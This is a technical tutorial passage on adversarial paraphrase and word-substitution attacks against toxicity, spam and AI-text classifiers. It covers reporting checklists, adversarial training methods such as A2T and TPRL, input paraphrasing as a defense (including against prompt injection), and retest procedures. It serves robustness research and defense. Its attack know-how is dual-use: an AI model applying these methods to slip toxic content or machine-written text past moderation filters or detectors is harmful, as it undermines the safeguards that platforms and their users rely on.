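Running a fresh attack on each classifier is closer to what a real attacker would do, since the attacker adapts to the classifier in use. However, this produces different variants for each classifier, and each set needs its own checks. An attack may also fail because its search works badly on a particular classifier, for example one whose scores are nearly always 0 or 1 and so give the search little guidance.

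The tester can combine the two methods by attacking each classifier separately and then giving every valid variant to all of them. Here is an invented result for two classifiers:

| Attacks developed against | Success rate on A | Success rate on B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 30% | 12% |
| Classifier B | 14% | 28% |

Someone who used only the attacks on A would conclude that B is much more robust. With fresh attacks, the two are nearly equal, at 30% and 28%. The other two figures show that the classifiers have mostly different weaknesses, so an attacker who can practice only on A would have limited success against B.

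### What a report must state

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) offered an early checklist for researchers who test defenses against adversarial examples. Tests that use language models to write or judge the variants need further details. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that mistakes in a comparison are often impossible to correct later unless the researchers have saved very detailed data. A report on a paraphrase test should state:

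1. The victim classifier's version and threshold, the date of the test, and whether the attack could see scores or only labels.
2. The source and number of the originals, how the tester selected them, and the classifier's accuracy on them before the attack.
3. The generator's version, prompt and temperature, the number of attempts and queries allowed per original, and the rule for stopping.
4. The number of refusals, corrupted outputs, invalid rewrites and valid variants, and how many of each changed the classifier's label.
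5. The checks for meaning and label, including any thresholds and whether they ran during or after the search.
6. How often an LLM judge wrongly accepted or rejected variants from this particular attack, according to people who read a sample.
7. The success rate among all attacked originals and among those with a valid variant, with confidence intervals, and the bounds for missing variants.
8. After-attack accuracy, with the accuracy before the attack on the same texts.
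9. Separate results for each class, and the classifier's error rate on ordinary harmless texts.
10. The success rate after one attempt and after the full number of attempts.
11. The plain-paraphrase baseline with the same number of attempts and the same checks, plus reruns of the unchanged originals if the classifier's answers vary.
12. Whether the tester developed the attacks against this classifier or reused attacks developed against another.
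13. Where other researchers can get the originals, the variants and the individual judgments, or why the tester has withheld them.

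## Retraining on the filtered attacks and testing again

Adversarial training can help repair a classifier by retraining it on adversarial examples together with its ordinary training data. The developer generates variants of texts from the training set, keeps the valid ones that fool the classifier, and gives each the label of its original. The developer then retrains the classifier and attacks it again.

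Write L(x, y) for the loss, a number that is large when the classifier gives the label y of text x a low score. Ordinary training lowers the average of L(x, y). Adversarial training lowers the average of

L(x, y) + α L(x′, y),

where x′ is an adversarial example made from x, and α determines how much it counts. The label in the second term comes from the original, and nothing in the formula checks that it still applies.

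### How invalid variants spoil the training data

In the earlier example with 1,000 toxic texts, the classifier classified 326 of the generator's replies as harmless, but only 132 were adversarial examples. If a developer collected a similar batch from training texts and labeled every reply toxic, about 60% of the additions would be unsuitable. The classifier would learn from the 90 refusals that "Sorry, I cannot assist with that" is toxic, and it would learn to flag ordinary complaints from softened rewrites such as "I disagree with how this forum is run".

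A retest without filters would hide the damage. If the retrained classifier flagged all 90 refusals but treated every other reply as before, the apparent attack success rate would fall from 36.2% to 26.2%, while the true rate would stay at 14.7%.

### A2T: a cheaper attack for training

An attack used for training has to run on thousands of texts, and run again whenever the classifier changes. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) introduces A2T ("Attacking to Training"), a faster word-substitution attack designed for this purpose.

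Instead of deleting words one at a time to rank them, as TextFooler does, A2T uses gradients, which measure how steeply the loss changes when the numbers inside the classifier change. If the embedding of a word w has the entries e₁, e₂ and so on, its importance is

I(w) = |∂L/∂e₁| + |∂L/∂e₂| + …

One forward and one backward pass through the classifier give this value for every word at once. The calculation requires the model's weights, which a developer has. A2T also uses a smaller sentence encoder that needs a tenth of the memory. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 long film reviews, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler and 8,760 for TextFooler with gradient ranking, so most of the saving came from the ranking.

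A2T's constraints are fairly strict. It may replace at most 10% of the words, and the variant's cosine similarity to the original must be at least 0.9.

Training starts with one epoch, or pass through the data, on unaltered texts. Before each of three further epochs, the program shuffles the training set and attacks the current classifier, skipping texts on which the attack fails, until it has adversarial examples equal in number to 20% of the set. In a trial on long film reviews, 20% gave a more robust classifier than larger shares did. The attack can query the classifier up to 200 times per text during training and 2,000 times during testing, while TextFooler and the other attacks used for testing can query it up to 5,000 times.

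The table compares BERT classifiers before and after this training. The last column gives the retrained classifier's accuracy on 1,000 TextFooler variants that had fooled the ordinary one.

| Texts | Accuracy on unaltered texts | A2T success rate | TextFooler success rate | Accuracy on old TextFooler variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 94.0% → 94.5% | 42.9% → 12.7% | 85.0% → 66.0% | 94.0% |
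| Short film reviews | 85.4% → 85.6% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 57.6% |
| Business reviews | 96.3% → 96.7% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 87.2% |
| Sentence pairs | 90.3% → 90.2% | 53.3% → 15.6% | 97.5% → 92.2% | 42.0% |

Accuracy on unaltered texts hardly changed, and the classifiers became much harder to fool with A2T. The retrained classifier correctly labeled 87.2% of the old TextFooler variants of business reviews, but a new TextFooler attack succeeded slightly more often than before. Testing only on the old variants would have made the problem look nearly solved.

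Retraining gave some protection against other attacks. The success rate of particle swarm optimization, which takes its substitutes from HowNet, fell from 43.8% to 16.5% on long film reviews. TextFooler's constraints are looser than A2T's, so some of its remaining successes probably come from invalid variants, for which the classifier should change its answer.

Yoo and Qi also trained with A2T-MLM, a version that takes replacement words from BERT's predictions and so changes the meaning more often. This training lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered texts in all four tasks, by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points. They suspect that a classifier can look "falsely robust" on texts altered this way, because it scores well by giving them the original label even when that label no longer fits.

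Morris and colleagues found that retraining brought no significant gain, which conflicts less with these results than it seems to. They retrained on short film reviews, where A2T lowered TextFooler's success rate by only one point. They also added a single fixed set of variants, whereas A2T generates new ones against the current classifier before each epoch. A2T's large gains are mainly against its own attack and on longer texts.

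### TPRL: a paraphraser trained to find errors

Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, used rewrites of whole sentences instead. Their method, TPRL, starts with FLAN-T5, an open language model from Google, and trains it on 76,857 pairs of paraphrases that differ in wording and word order. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for paraphrases that confuse a particular classifier. The reward for a rewrite x′ is

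r = 0.5 × (1 − p(y | x′)) + 0.5 × MI(x, x′),

where p(y | x′) is the classifier's score for the correct label. MI, or mutual implication, is the average of the entailment scores in the two directions. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original way of writing.

Because MI is an average, a high score in one direction can make up for a low one in the other. In an example with invented scores, the original is "This film is dreadful". The paraphrase "This film is terrible" has an MI of 0.96 and a score of 0.95 for negative, so its reward is 0.505. "This film is not very good" might get entailment scores of 0.98 and 0.06, for an MI of 0.52. If its score for negative is 0.30, its reward is 0.61. The softened version gets the higher reward and also passes TPRL's final filter, which requires an MI of at least 0.5. Requiring a minimum entailment score in each direction would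 exclude it.

Kassem and Saad tested five classifiers on four tasks: sentiment, news topics, hate speech and offensive tweets. They added an average of 135 to 3,825 paraphrases, depending on the dataset, and retrained each classifier from scratch. Accuracy on the original test sets rose in 19 of 23 comparisons and fell in the other four. Most changes were about one percentage point or less, so some may be due to chance.

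The next table shows accuracy on adversarial test texts, averaged over the five classifiers. In each row, the same method produced the training and test texts. The last column gives the share of film review variants that human raters judged to have kept the original sentiment, based on a small sample of 31 to 36 variants per method.

| Source of the variants | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Label kept |
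|---|---|---|---|
| TPRL | 37.7% | 45.4% | 72% |
| StyleAdv (changes of style) | 30.9% | 52.2% | 32% |
| SCPN (changes of sentence structure) | 78.6% | 72.3% | 52% |
| FLAN-T5 without reinforcement learning | 70.0% | 70.6% | Not rated |

Training on StyleAdv's output seems to bring the largest gain, but the original label was no longer correct for about two-thirds of its sampled variants. A classifier can score well on such a test by learning to repeat the wrong labels. This training also lowered accuracy on the original film review sentences for all five classifiers, and one fell to 49.9%, no better than guessing between two labels.

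TPRL's gain of about 8 points is more believable, though the retrained classifiers still misclassified more than half of its test texts. Some of these are not real errors, because some of the paraphrases are invalid. The test texts also came from the same kind of paraphraser as the training texts, so the gain may not extend to other kinds.

### When paraphrases make a detector worse

In *DeBERTa-ConPara* (October 2026), Mady, Li and colleagues found that adding paraphrases to the training data can do more harm than good. They trained a detector of AI-written text and tried to make it less sensitive to rewording. They used a small FLAN-T5 model to paraphrase training texts and kept paraphrases with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 to the original. They also tried a contrastive loss, which trains the detector to give a text and its paraphrase similar embeddings while keeping the two classes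 apart.

| Training | Summaries, translations and paraphrases (HC3-SI) | Texts from many sources (MAGE) | Attacked and unattacked texts (RAID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.04% | 93.15% | 97.65% |
| With contrastive loss (medium weight) | 85.01% | 92.59% | 97.18% |
| With paraphrases | 84.51% | 90.35% | Not tested |
| With both | 84.35% | 89.30% | 95.88% |

The first two columns of results show balanced accuracy, the average of the detector's accuracies on human-written and machine-written texts. The last column shows the share of machine-written texts the detector catches when it wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. The combination gained 0.3 points on HC3-SI but lost almost 4 on MAGE and 1.8 on RAID.

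Mady and colleagues think that grouping texts by meaning made the detector less sensitive to the stylistic details that distinguish machine-written text. This problem should be smaller in sentiment classification, where the label depends on what the text says. If the training data included paraphrases of human-written texts that were still labeled "human", the detector also learned to accept some machine-written wording.

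Two other measures did help. The detector trained on raw attacked texts, and a program replaced look-alike letters and removed invisible characters just before classification. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the two measures together raised the share of attacked texts caught from 11% to 97% for look-alike letters and from 1% to 97% for invisible spaces. For paraphrased texts, the share rose only from 83% to 90%, the lowest final figure for any attack.

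Cleaning the training texts in the same way had backfired because it turned many attacked texts back into exact copies of their originals, and the deduplication step then deleted them. Removing near-duplicates from a training set could likewise delete close paraphrases.

Adding more attack data can also reduce detection on other datasets. When Mady and colleagues trained on about six times as many RAID texts, the detection rate rose by 0.55 points on RAID but fell by 3.42 points on MAGE.

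### Paraphrasing the input as a defense

A developer can also leave the classifier unchanged and have a language model paraphrase every incoming text first, to try to remove the wording that fools the classifier. Sultana and colleagues tried this on successful variants from StaDec and DyDec, and on a prompt injection attack, which adds instructions for a language model to ignore its task. The table gives the mitigation rate, the share of successful attacks that the paraphrasing undid.

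| Task | GPT-4o, DyDec | GPT-4o, StaDec | Llama-3-70B, DyDec | Llama-3-70B, StaDec | Llama-3-70B, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 21.6% | 40.0% | 16.4% | 21.1% | 54.1% |
| Other spam | 25.2% | 27.0% | 18.7% | 14.3% | 88.5% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 2.2% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 0% | 9.0% |
| Toxic comments | 1.4% | 7.9% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 36.4% |
| False political statements | 10.0% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 0% | 55.1% |

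The defense worked best against prompt injection, probably because a paraphrase often drops or garbles the added instructions. It undid some of the spam attacks but almost none of those on hateful tweets. Sultana and colleagues say this is because the paraphrasing model tends to neutralize hateful content. Many of the hateful variants had also been softened already, so the defense could not recover insults they no longer contained.

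Paraphrasing could even help someone post an unaltered insult, because the paraphrasing model could soften it and the filter would miss it if it checked only the paraphrase. If the paraphrasing model refuses, the filter receives only a polite apology. Checking both the original and the paraphrase, and flagging the text if either looks toxic, would prevent these misses but add false alarms. Tests of this defense should attack the paraphraser and the classifier together, since a real attacker would face both.

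### Whether the gains carry over to new attacks

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that adversarial training protects mainly against attacks similar to those used in training.

In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained spam filters on some kinds of attack and tested them on others. The training protected the filters almost as well against similar edits, but much less against look-alike letters from other alphabets. The attacks changed characters and single words, so the study does not show what would happen with paraphrases.

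The evidence for paraphrases is mixed. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) reports that detectors trained on texts paraphrased once also worked well on texts paraphrased twice, and that training on the twice-paraphrased texts improved the results little. This is transfer to a stronger version of the same attack, which is easier than transfer to a new attack.

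Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied models that rank search results or grade chatbot answers. They trained the models to give a text and its paraphrase similar scores, but this improved robustness so little that they left it out of their combined method. Combining several other kinds of training gave stronger protection than any one of them alone.

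*destroR* (2025), a study of Bangla text classifiers, also found that training on a variety of attacks worked better. The paraphrase attack succeeded 14.1% of the time after training on all the attacks, compared with 16.4% after training on paraphrases alone. The study does not include the rates before retraining, so its results don't show how much either kind of training helped.

### The retest

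A retest should show whether the classifier resists new attacks and what it has lost in exchange.

1. Before generating anything, divide the originals into a training group and a test group, and keep every variant with its original. Salman and colleagues made their training attacks from messages in the test set, which can make the retrained filter look better than it is.
2. Train a control classifier with the same number of additional plain paraphrases. Repeat both trainings with several random seeds, because two runs on the same data can differ by more than the gain.
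3. Run a fresh attack on the old classifier, the control and the retrained classifier, with the same checks and query budget for each. Compare them on originals that all three get right.
4. Repeat the attack with a generator that supplied no training texts, and with a different kind of attack, such as word substitution.
5. Try a larger query budget too. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 rounds of edits because smaller budgets made models look misleadingly robust.
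6. Measure accuracy on unaltered texts, separately for each class.
7. Have the generators paraphrase harmless texts as well, check that the results are still harmless, and count how many the classifier flags.

Checking harmless paraphrases is especially important for a toxicity filter. If every machine-paraphrased text in the training data is toxic, the classifier can learn to recognize the generator's style instead of the insults. Here is an invented result, without the control:

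| Measure | Old classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic originals caught | 90% | 91% |
| Harmless originals wrongly flagged | 5% | 5% |
| Old adversarial examples that still get past | 100% | 8% |
| Fresh attack, same generator | 20% | 11% |
| Fresh attack, new generator | 22% | 20% |
| Harmless paraphrases wrongly flagged, same generator | 6% | 17% |

The retrained classifier catches nearly all the old adversarial examples and does as well as before on unaltered texts. But it catches hardly any more of the new generator's attacks, and it flags nearly three times as many harmless paraphrases as before. It has probably learned to treat the first generator's style as a sign of toxicity. The developer can add harmless paraphrases from the first generator to the training data, so that the style no longer predicts the label, and use more than one generator for the toxic variants.

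After each retraining, the developer can add newly found adversarial examples from the training group and repeat the process. The developer's choice of generators and settings will gradually adapt to the test group, even if none of its texts enter the training data. The developer should therefore set aside a third group of originals and attack them only once, after the last retraining.
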